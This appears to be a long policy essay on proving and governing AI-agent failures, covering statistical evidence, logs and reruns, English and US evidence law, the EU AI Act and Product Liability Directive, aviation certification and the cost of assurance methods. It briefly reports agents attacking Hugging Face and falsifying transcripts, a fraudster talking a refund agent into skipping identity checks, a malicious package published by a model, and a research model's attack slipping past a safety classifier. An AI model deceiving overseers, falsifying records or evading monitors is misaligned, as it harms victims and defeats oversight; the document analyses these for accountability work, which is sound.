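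The 99.99% is also a rate across all runs, when the relevant group is the runs that customers complain about. At this rate, a million requests a year lead to 100 unchecked refunds. Suppose that all 100 victims complain, and that 50 other customers make the same complaint by mistake or dishonestly. Two-thirds of the complaints are then true. But a customer can't simply rely on the two-thirds either, because a court that accepted it as proof would have to rule for all 150, including the 50 whose complaints were false, just as Cohen's organisers would win against all 1,000 spectators.

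The identity tool's log is evidence about this one run. If the log works and the tool records every call, the entry is missing because the agent never called the tool, and a call would have left an entry. The log then meets both Thomson's requirement and that of Enoch and colleagues. A transcript that the agent has falsified, as some of the Hugging Face attackers did, could look the same whatever the agent did, so it would be no more sensitive than the certificate.

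A sound proof that the refund tool never pays an unchecked customer logically covers every run, including the disputed one. It is neither a rate nor a trace of the event, and the two accounts seem to disagree about it. Thomson could accept the proof because the check inside the tool helps to determine whether each payment goes ahead. But the proof isn't sensitive, because if the agent had somehow paid without a check, the same proof would still be in the shop's files, with one of its assumptions false.

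I think a court should still consider the proof but ask for evidence that the assumptions held during this run. A record of the tool's version and permissions at the time of the payment would provide it.

### When reruns rarely repeat the act

Suppose the log is complete and shows that the agent paid without a check. An expert reruns the model from the same point, and it pays without a check in only 5% of the reruns, a rate similar to the 5.5% of Anthropic's reruns in which the research model stopped. The shop's lawyer argues that something the agent does one time in 20 can't be more likely than not to have happened.

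This confuses how likely the payment was beforehand with how strong the evidence is that it happened. If we drew last week's lottery again, we would almost certainly get a different winner, but that casts no doubt on who won.

The 5% rate does matter if the log may be wrong. Suppose the log shows an unchecked payment in 1 of every 1,000 runs that had none. In 100,000 runs like this one, the agent would make about 5,000 unchecked payments and the log would falsely show about 95 more, so an entry showing one is about 98% likely to be true. If the agent made such payments in only 1 run in 10,000, there would be about 10 real ones and 100 false ones, and the entry would probably be wrong. If thousands of faithful reruns produce no unchecked payment, a court should therefore want a second record, such as the bank's.

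The customer may also have to prove that a particular failing by the shop caused the payment. Suppose the shop forgot to tell the agent to ignore claims about earlier checks, and adding this instruction lowers the rate of such payments from 5% to 0.1%. By the (p − q)/p bound, at least 98% of these payments would not have happened with the instruction. If adding it lowers the rate only to 4%, the bound is 20%, which is not enough to prove causation.

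The bound exceeds one half exactly when p is more than twice q. American courts often use the same threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals. In 1995 a federal appeals court considered claims by families who blamed Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, for birth defects. The court required them to show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

Even the 98% is evidence about a rate, because the reruns would give the same percentages whether or not the missing instruction made the difference in this run. So the log can prove the act in the way Thomson and Enoch and colleagues want, but the proof of its cause is still statistical. I would still trust the reruns more than most drug studies, because every rerun uses the same model and conversation, while a drug study has to combine different patients. If the operator saved the seed, the expert can also add the instruction and rerun the conversation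 with the original random draws. This comes closer to showing what would have happened in this run, although the result depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

The 5% rate is most damaging to the shop as evidence of fault, which the customer has to prove unless a statute presumes a defect. If the shop knew that one in 20 such conversations ended in an unchecked payment, it can't easily argue that this payment was bad luck.

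### The English presumption

An English court would presume that the computer behind the shop's log was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Courts have applied this presumption since 2000. Before then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer document to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing that section. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), summarises the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. If the other side shows that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it worked.

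The presumption came from an older one about mechanical instruments. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) criticises this analogy. People usually notice when a clock is broken, but a program can process a million transactions correctly and get the next one wrong. The presumption treats a claim about a rate, that computers mostly work, as a finding that a particular computer was working on a particular day.

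When Horizon, the accounting system in Post Office branches, reported that money was missing, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. Either missing cash or a software fault could produce a shortfall in Horizon's figures. Although a shortfall looked like evidence about one event, it could not by itself distinguish a thief from an honest subpostmaster.

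Subpostmasters could in principle rebut the presumption by pointing to a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that would have revealed one. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* discusses the case of Seema Misra, whom a jury convicted of theft in 2010 although she had blamed Horizon for the shortfall. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021. The court blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, so the presumption was only part of the cause. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in May 2024.

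Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025. It suggested that new rules should cover software-generated output, including AI output, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. An agent's record would be hard to classify because it contains both recorded payments and statements the agent generated about them.

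In February 2026 the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed making prosecutors show that their hardware and software were reliable, as Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. A revised version in March would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House that the minister preferred to use the Criminal Procedure Rules. Citing a letter from the minister, he added that France, Germany and India are all stricter about computer evidence. Chakrabarti then withdrew the amendment.

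Ten days later, the committee that writes those rules met but did not discuss the subject (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, *Minutes*, 2026). *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, largely concern other matters, such as sentencing hearings and court officers' powers. The presumption still appears to apply in December 2026.

The presumption that computers work correctly also applies in civil cases, according to Computer Weekly, so it could affect the refund dispute. If the shop's log shows that the customer passed the check, the customer needs some evidence of a fault, but the shop has the records. Hansard reports that Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how people could make their case without proper access to the system.

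An agent's unreliable behaviour may not count as a fault. A refund agent that pays without checking the customer's identity in 3% of certain conversations can be running exactly as its developers built it, on a working computer. A presumption that the computer was working would then be correct, but it would give no reason to believe the agent when it writes, "I have checked your identity."

### Daubert and proposed Rule 707

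American federal judges have to examine expert evidence before a jury hears it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), an earlier stage of the Bendectin case, the Supreme Court listed factors for them to consider: whether the method has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field accepts it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judges' duty to testimony from engineers and other technical experts. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main requirements, and since 2023 it has stated that whoever offers the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets them.

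Rates are useful at this stage because the judge is deciding only whether the expert's method is good enough for the jury to hear about, not what happened to the £60. An expert who uses reruns to find the cause of the payment could plant known errors in other runs and report how often the method finds them. The expert would still need the log to connect the result to this customer.

Rule 702 leaves a gap when nobody testifies as an expert. According to an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from telling the jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

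Proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 requirements to such evidence. The first draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Many commenters thought the term too broad, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, taken literally, it included any computer printout. Others worried that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, replied that courts can already admit such output without one.

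The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, revised the text in May but did not send it forward. The new draft, which applies only to AI, ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether those tests resembled the case, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence unless an expert shows how the system was trained and that its error rate is low.

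Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any rule was then more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether it needed a rule at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In December 2026, federal courts therefore still rely on Daubert and Rule 702. Utah has its own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which took effect on 6 March (Utah Courts, *Rules of Evidence*, 2026).

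The federal draft would probably not cover the shop's payment log, because a record that £60 left the account at 14:03 isn't an expert opinion. It could cover an AI investigator's report concluding from the log that the customer's message caused the payment. Reruns would matter much more for that report than for the payment itself. The payment happened even if the agent would make it in only 5% of reruns, but a court would have almost no reason to believe a conclusion that the investigator reaches in only 5% of its own reruns.

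## Approval before deployment and liability after harm

A court hears about the missing £60 only after the money has gone. A government could instead make the shop prove that its agent is safe before any customer uses it. A company needs a certificate to get approval, but a victim who sues needs an explanation, because a claimant who can't show what caused a loss will usually fail.

### When to regulate and when to rely on lawsuits

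The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a journal in 1984) compares liability and regulation as ways of controlling accidents and identifies four factors that determine which works better.

Liability works better than approval when companies know more about their risks than the government does, because a company that will have to pay for harm has a reason to act on what it knows. The shop knows how many refunds it handles and what its refund tool checks, while a regulator would have to ask. But the shop knows little about the LLM it rents. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) knows much more about its own model, though not always enough. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it ended. A public body such as AISI, which tests models from several developers, may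 also notice things that a developer has missed.

Liability works badly when a company can't pay for the harm it might do. This hardly matters for the shop, which can afford to repay £60. But suppose a frontier model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing £100 billion of damage, and a £20 million precaution would halve this chance. The precaution prevents an expected £50 million of damage, so it's worth buying. But if the developer has only £10 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it an expected £5 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Insurance would help only if someone would sell a policy large enough to cover the damage.

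Liability also works badly when companies can expect to avoid being sued. The shop is the harder case here. Suppose it could prevent 100 unchecked refunds of £60 a year by spending £2,000. If all 100 victims would claim, preventing the refunds saves the shop £6,000 in compensation. If only 20 would claim, it saves £1,200, and the shop is better off leaving the fault alone. Frontier developers may avoid being sued because nobody can trace the harm to them. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it didn't know whose model was responsible.

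Liability usually costs less to administer, because courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check everyone. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that complying with EU rules for certain high-risk AI systems adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system. That is several times what the shop's customers would lose in a year, but negligible for a frontier developer.

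Shavell concluded that existing practice broadly follows these factors. Governments mostly leave ordinary accidents to the courts and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, the refund agent resembles an ordinary accident risk, while a frontier model resembles a serious hazard such as a chemical plant.

### Why the two work better together

Neither approval before deployment nor liability after harm is reliable alone, and using both is generally better. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that regulation is flawed because the regulator doesn't know each company's risk, and liability is flawed because some companies won't be sued or can't pay in full for the harm they cause.

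An example with invented figures shows why. Without identity checks, a small shop's agent would cost customers £4,000 a year and a large shop's agent £40,000. Basic checks cost either shop £1,000 a year and prevent half the losses. Strict checks cost £4,000 and prevent 90%. The regulator can't tell the two shops apart, and only one victim in four claims successfully. The table adds the cost of the checks to the losses that remain:

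| Policy | Small shop | Large shop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict checks required, no liability | Strict checks, £4,400 | Strict checks, £8,000 | £12,400 |
| Liability alone | No checks, £4,000 | Strict checks, £8,000 | £12,000 |
| Basic checks required, plus liability | Basic checks, £3,000 | Strict checks, £8,000 | £11,000 |

With both a rule and liability, each shop takes the precautions that suit its risk. The rule can be looser than it would have to be alone, because the threat of claims gives the large shop a reason to do more than the minimum.

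This depends on victims being able to prove their cases. If only one in 20 succeeds, the large shop saves money by stopping at basic checks, and the total under the combined policy rises to £24,000. It would then be better for the regulator to require strict checks from everyone. So when agents keep poor records, or nobody can explain their runs, regulators have to write stricter rules for all companies, including those whose agents do little harm.

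### How aviation combines them

Aviation has used both prior approval and liability for decades. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that each failure that could destroy the aircraft is expected less than once in 10⁹ flight hours. Regulators derived this number from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per 10⁶ flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10⁷ hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each at most a hundredth of that rate, or one per 10⁹ hours.

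Testing can't demonstrate such a low rate, so manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If a sensor fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that three independent sensors all fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁹. This calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. Three copies of the same program will all make the same mistake, so regulators don't accept a failure probability for software. Instead they require a disciplined development process, with more checks when a failure would be worse. Three copies of one LLM reviewing each other's refunds wouldn't be independent either.

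After approval, airliners carry recorders that survive crashes and store at least the last 25 hours of flight data. An independent body investigates each accident. Under international rules, the sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. US law also keeps the investigators' reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, which gives companies and crews less reason to withhold information. Regulators can then order a repair to every aircraft of the same type.

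Victims' families can seek compensation separately. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline on an international flight must pay proven damages for a passenger's death up to a fixed limit, about 152,000 units of an international reserve currency, even if it did nothing wrong. It can avoid paying damages above that limit by proving that it wasn't negligent.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the value and the limits of this system. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The flight recorders showed that a flight-control function had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the function more powerful during development and assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. The regulator approved the aircraft on that basis. Investigators found the flaw that approval had missed, and the redesigned function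 compares two sensors. But the fleet kept flying for more than four months after the first crash, although investigators already had the flight data from that crash.

### What agents lack

An aircraft type stays nearly the same for decades, and the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes. What investigators learn from one crash therefore applies to thousands of other aircraft. A hosted LLM can change without notice, and a new version can fail far more or far less often than the last, so an approval or an accident report could be out of date within weeks.

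The envelope changes less often than the LLM. The shop might keep the same refund tool for years while replacing the LLM several times, so a regulator could approve the tool much as aviation regulators approve an aircraft type. Approval would cover rules that the tool can enforce but not, for example, whether the agent gives honest advice.

Agents also have no standard recorder, and no independent investigator has a right to the records. METR could study the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to supply transcripts, but another company might not.

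An agent is in one respect easier to investigate than an aircraft. An investigator with the right model can restart an agent from any step and repeat the run 1,000 times, which is impossible with the last hour of a crashed flight and its pilots. A developer can also repair every copy of a hosted agent in an afternoon. A law that required operators to preserve the exact model after a serious incident would make better use of both advantages. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act partly does this. Until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter a high-risk system in ways that could affect later analysis of the cause.

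### The AI Act: assessment, logs and explanations

The AI Act sets its main obligations by type of use. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product covered by Annex I, or if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit. Three of the Act's articles correspond closely to certification, recording and explanation.

Article 43 requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. Unlike in aircraft approval, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) does the assessment itself for most Annex III uses. Among these uses, only biometric systems may need an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

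Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Companies must keep these logs for at least six months. The article doesn't require them to save everything needed to repeat a run, such as the sampling seed, so a company could comply and still be unable to repeat one.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, the company that uses the system. The official text, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

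Suppose an agent refuses a customer credit but would have approved the same application in 40% of reruns. The deployer could describe the main elements of the refusal, such as the customer's income and debts, without mentioning the 40%. The consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, the explanation should include the 40%, since it may be the customer's best argument for a second look. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, notes that the right to explanation may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with a right in the EU's data protection law.

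None of this applies in practice yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the classification rules for high-risk systems and the duties that depend on them:

| Provision | Uses in Annex III | Products in Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| Classification and logging (Articles 6 and 12) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Formally August 2026, but depends on classification | The same |
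| Explanation (Article 86) | Formally August 2026, but depends on classification | Not covered |

The delay happened mainly because companies had no technical standards to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A company that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Without standards, a provider that assesses its own agent must also decide what counts as accurate enough.

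Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It isn't clear whether putting a new LLM in an unchanged harness counts as a significant change. If it does, most agents will soon lose the exemption. Otherwise, a company could replace the model that makes an agent's decisions without having to assess the result.

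### The Product Liability Directive: easier proof for victims

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It explicitly includes software and covers products that companies first market or use commercially on or after 9 December 2026. A correction in May added 9 December itself, which neither the old law nor the new one would have covered.

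Each member state has to write the Directive into national law by that date, because a directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company. Some states are late. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. But two provisions address the problem that the subpostmasters faced, which is that the other side holds the records. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if:

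- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. Even without these conditions, a court must presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

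In at least some cases, these rules reverse the English presumption that computers work. Failure rates can also prove more under them than in an ordinary lawsuit. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective because its product group failed much more often than normal, without proof that the particular device was faulty. By the same reasoning, an agent that skips identity checks far more often than similar agents might be defective. The claimant would still have to establish that a skipped check caused the damage, though a court might presume this.

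### One refund under both laws

Suppose the shop builds a refund agent and starts using it on 10 December 2026 in an EU country that has adopted the Directive. A fraudster gets the agent to skip the identity check and send him a €60 refund the shop owed a customer.

Retail refunds aren't among the high-risk uses in Annex III, so the shop doesn't need a conformity assessment or logs, and the customer has no right to an explanation under Article 86. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the Act, places chatbots among the systems with specific transparency duties. The agent must therefore tell customers that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. These duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

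Under the Product Liability Directive, the shop counts as the manufacturer because it developed the software for its own use. But the customer has no claim under it, because it covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that this excludes purely financial loss. The customer has to rely on the contract, which the Directive doesn't affect. That claim is easier because the shop still owes the customer the €60 it paid to someone else, whatever happened inside the agent.

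Suppose the agent also closed the customer's account and permanently erased the family photographs in it. The Directive covers private data, so the customer can claim for the resulting losses. Evidence that the photographs disappeared during a chat the customer never took part in should make the claim plausible, and the shop must then disclose its records of the run. Deleting a customer's files on a stranger's request looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect.

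The shop would have trouble defending itself:

- It can't reduce what it owes the customer by blaming the fraudster, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability.
- It can't escape by showing that the fault arrived in a later update, if the update was within its control.
- It can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But if 30,000 test runs would probably have revealed the fault, the defect was discoverable, however rare it was. Countries may also remove this defence.

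If the LLM itself was defective, its developer may be liable too, as the manufacturer of a component. The customer could claim the full amount from either company, and neither can use its terms of service to exclude the claim.

Article 9 of the Directive covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a company that never logged the agent's run may have nothing to disclose. The AI Act requires logs, but only for high-risk systems. Companies may delete those logs after six months, whereas a victim has three years to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The Directive also protects only people, not companies, and a developer is not liable for a product that it has neither marketed nor put into service. Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI, whose agents mostly ran on an unreleased research model.

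The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid calls for new rules. Stanciuc (October 2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

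### Licensing models before release

The AI Act doesn't require a developer to get a government licence before releasing a general-purpose model. NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on technology policy, sets out the arguments over such a requirement in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a longer report.

Supporters of approval before deployment want companies to prove that their products aren't harmful, so that victims or underfunded agencies don't have to prove harm. Several organisations, including OpenAI, supported licensing or close review of the most capable models in comments to the agency, usually because they feared catastrophes. Shavell's analysis supports their position on these models, since no company could pay for a catastrophe afterwards.

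Opponents argued that licensing would protect large companies from competition because startups would struggle to afford it. This is a strong objection to licensing all AI systems, which NTIA itself called impractical, but a weaker one to licensing only the few models that already cost enormous sums to train. Another objection is that if a regulator had to approve every change, a model with a dangerous flaw would stay in use while its developer waited for permission to fix it. A rule could let developers tighten a model's operating limits immediately and require approval only for new capabilities.

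Applicants would also have difficulty showing that an LLM should be approved. A manufacturer can calculate an aircraft's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody can do this for an LLM, and a proof about the envelope doesn't cover every use a model might have. A licence would therefore depend mostly on tests, and the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in its comments that assessments before deployment may miss how a system behaves in use.

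The US government has since explicitly ruled out mandatory licences before deployment. It did so in an executive order of 2 June 2026, which also set up voluntary national security assessments, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). In the same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Export licensing limits who can receive a model abroad but does not prevent a developer from releasing it at home.

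Congress has considered stronger powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published in September, describes a Senate draft that combines a legal duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models. This would be close to the joint use that Shavell recommends. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. An earlier House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

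### Approval in stages

Some researchers would replace the single yes-or-no decision with stages, as regulators do for drugs. In the United States, drug trials usually start with 20 to 100 people, then expand to several hundred, and then to as many as 3,000. Even the largest trials can miss rare side effects, so monitoring continues after approval. By the rule of three (3/n), a side effect that appears in none of 3,000 patients could still affect 1 in 1,000.

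The regulator would approve an autonomous system for particular uses in particular settings. Developers would begin with formal models and laboratory tests, while the design is still easy to change. They would then test the system in deliberately difficult real situations, under close control, to find out where it fails. The system would enter ordinary use only after that, with heavy monitoring at first, and a bad result at any point could send it back a stage. A delivery drone might start in an industrial park with little public traffic before flying over a town.

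The shop could run its own version, accepting a larger possible loss as the agent builds a record without failures. In the first stage, the agent handles 3,000 real conversations, but a member of staff approves every refund. If the agent never tries to skip an identity check, its rate of doing so is probably below 1 in 1,000. The shop then lets it refund up to £10 per customer without approval in the next 30,000 conversations. At that rate, the shop would expect at most 30 unchecked refunds, worth up to £300 in total. If the agent skips no checks in these conversations either, its rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. The shop can then raise the limit to £100 for the next 300,000 conversations, where it would again expect at most 30 unchecked refunds, worth up to £3,000.

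This works as long as the later conversations resemble the earlier ones. A drug doesn't change between trials, but if the LLM were updated, the shop would have to supervise another 3,000 conversations. Fraudsters, unlike diseases, can also act strategically. They might ignore an agent that can pay only £10 and start attacking when the limit rises to £100. The shop should therefore run hostile tests at each stage instead of relying on whoever happens to write in.

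The EU's AI Act already allows supervised trials in "regulatory sandboxes", and each member state should have at least one running by August 2027. The Digital Omnibus also expands testing in real-world conditions outside the sandboxes. Such trials need their own legal framework because tests can do harm too. Both of the July 2026 incidents happened during evaluations, so a scheme that began only when a company wanted to sell its model would have started too late to prevent either.

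## Which approach keeps up with more capable agents

A method scales well if the work needed for a given level of assurance grows slowly as agents improve. That work depends mainly on the length and number of runs, how many tools the agent has, and how often its LLM changes. The shop's staged trial has to restart whenever the LLM changes, so a shop that gets a new model every month may never finish it. Other methods don't have to restart after an update, but they work less well when runs are longer or the agent has more tools.

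### How quickly agents are improving

METR tracks agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes half the time. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, mostly software, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year.

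The doubling time seems reliable, but the horizons are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times are off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be 12 or 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

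Test results may also overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published about AI inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon grew tenfold a year, a 33-fold gap would mean that performance in real work trails test results by about 18 months. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the delay may be longer.

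Even if the slower estimate is right, companies will give agents longer jobs. The refund agent stops after 20 steps, but the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic analysed most closely lasted more than 2,000.

### What each approach costs

Suppose that an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it breaks the rule at least once in n steps is

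1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

A run of 20 steps has a 0.02% chance of failing, or 1 in 5,000, and a run of 1,000 steps has about a 1% chance. If a new version were ten times as reliable per step but its runs were 50 times as long, it would fail in five times as many runs.

In real agents, one fault makes another more likely in the same run. Mythos 5, for example, tended to continue with whatever it had started. The same number of bad steps therefore affects fewer runs, but each affected run does more damage.

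Testing gets more expensive in almost every way as agents become more capable. A test of 30,000 clean runs supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 however long the runs are, but a run of 1,000 steps costs about 50 times as much as one of 20. If a short run costs 10p, the longer runs raise the cost of the test from £3,000 to £150,000. If the company also goes from a million runs a year to ten million and still wants at most 100 failures, the test has to support a rate of 1 in 100,000, which costs £1.5 million. Repeating it for a new model every month would cost £18 million a year.

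A formal monitor needs only one lookup per action, so it takes little computing. False alarms are a bigger problem because they add up over longer runs. A monitor that wrongly stops 1 in 1,000 harmless actions interrupts 2% of 20-step runs but 63% of 1,000-step runs. An exact rule, such as the shop's identity check, avoids this as long as the database is right, but a monitor that uses an LLM doesn't, and its performance can also depend on which model it is checking. Anthropic tested the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's proposed actions before they take effect, on the incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's attack may have looked too much like a normal exercise.

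The work a proof takes depends on what the analyst has to list. The 22-state proof covers any number of runs of any length, and a new tool adds nothing to it if it can't affect payments or identity checks. By contrast, a proof that lists every sequence of K calls with D capabilities has to cover (D + 1)ᴷ sequences, according to Metere. With ten capabilities, each extra call multiplies the number of sequences by 11. Doubling the capabilities to 20 multiplies the number of eight-call sequences by 176.

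Explanation is the most sensitive to run length. Restarting the refund agent 100 times from each of its 20 steps costs £200. A run of 1,000 steps has 50 times as many starting points, and each restart can cost 50 times as much, so the same method could cost up to £500,000. If the chance of failure rises steadily through the run, an investigator can instead restart from the middle, then from the middle of whichever half contains the decisive step, and so on. This takes ten starting points and costs about £5,000. Extra tools also make backups more likely, where either of two factors would have caused the failure. Going from 10 possible factors to 20 raises the number of pairs to test from 45 to 190.

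| Approach | Longer runs | More runs | More tools | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the envelope | No extra cost if the rule depends on a few facts, exponential if the proof lists sequences | No extra cost | Small if tools don't interact, otherwise multiplies | No extra cost |
| Monitoring | Proportional, plus more false alarms | Proportional | More rules to write | No extra cost for exact rules, new tests for an LLM monitor |
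| Sampling | Proportional | Proportional, if the number of failures must stay the same | More kinds of task to test | Starts again |
| Explanation by restarts | Up to the square of the length | Proportional to the number of failures | More combinations of causes | New restarts, and the old model has to be kept |

A proof about the envelope covers only rules that someone has managed to write down, although it looks best in this table. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that is all of sound, complete, scalable to large systems, faithful to the original rule's meaning and able to keep the agent useful. Runtime monitoring was the most mature of the enforcement methods they reviewed, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences.

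### Harm that nobody can undo

Cost isn't the only reason to prefer one approach. People who want certification can argue as follows:

1. Agents can do some kinds of harm that nobody can undo.
2. An explanation comes only after the harm.
3. More capable agents can do more of this harm before anyone responds.
4. Operators therefore need assurance about these kinds of harm before an agent runs.

Mythos 5's malicious package shows how little time there may be to respond. The public repository removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it.

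The best reply is that operators can delay an action instead of certifying the agent. The shop could hold each refund for a day to give staff time to cancel a wrong one. It could also ask a person to approve every payment. At 30 seconds each, approving a million refunds a year would take about 8,300 hours, or five full-time staff. In Metere's design, a person has to approve each irreversible action by default until there is evidence about the skill the agent is using. Investigators could then use the mistakes caught during these checks to prevent more serious ones, as they do in aviation.

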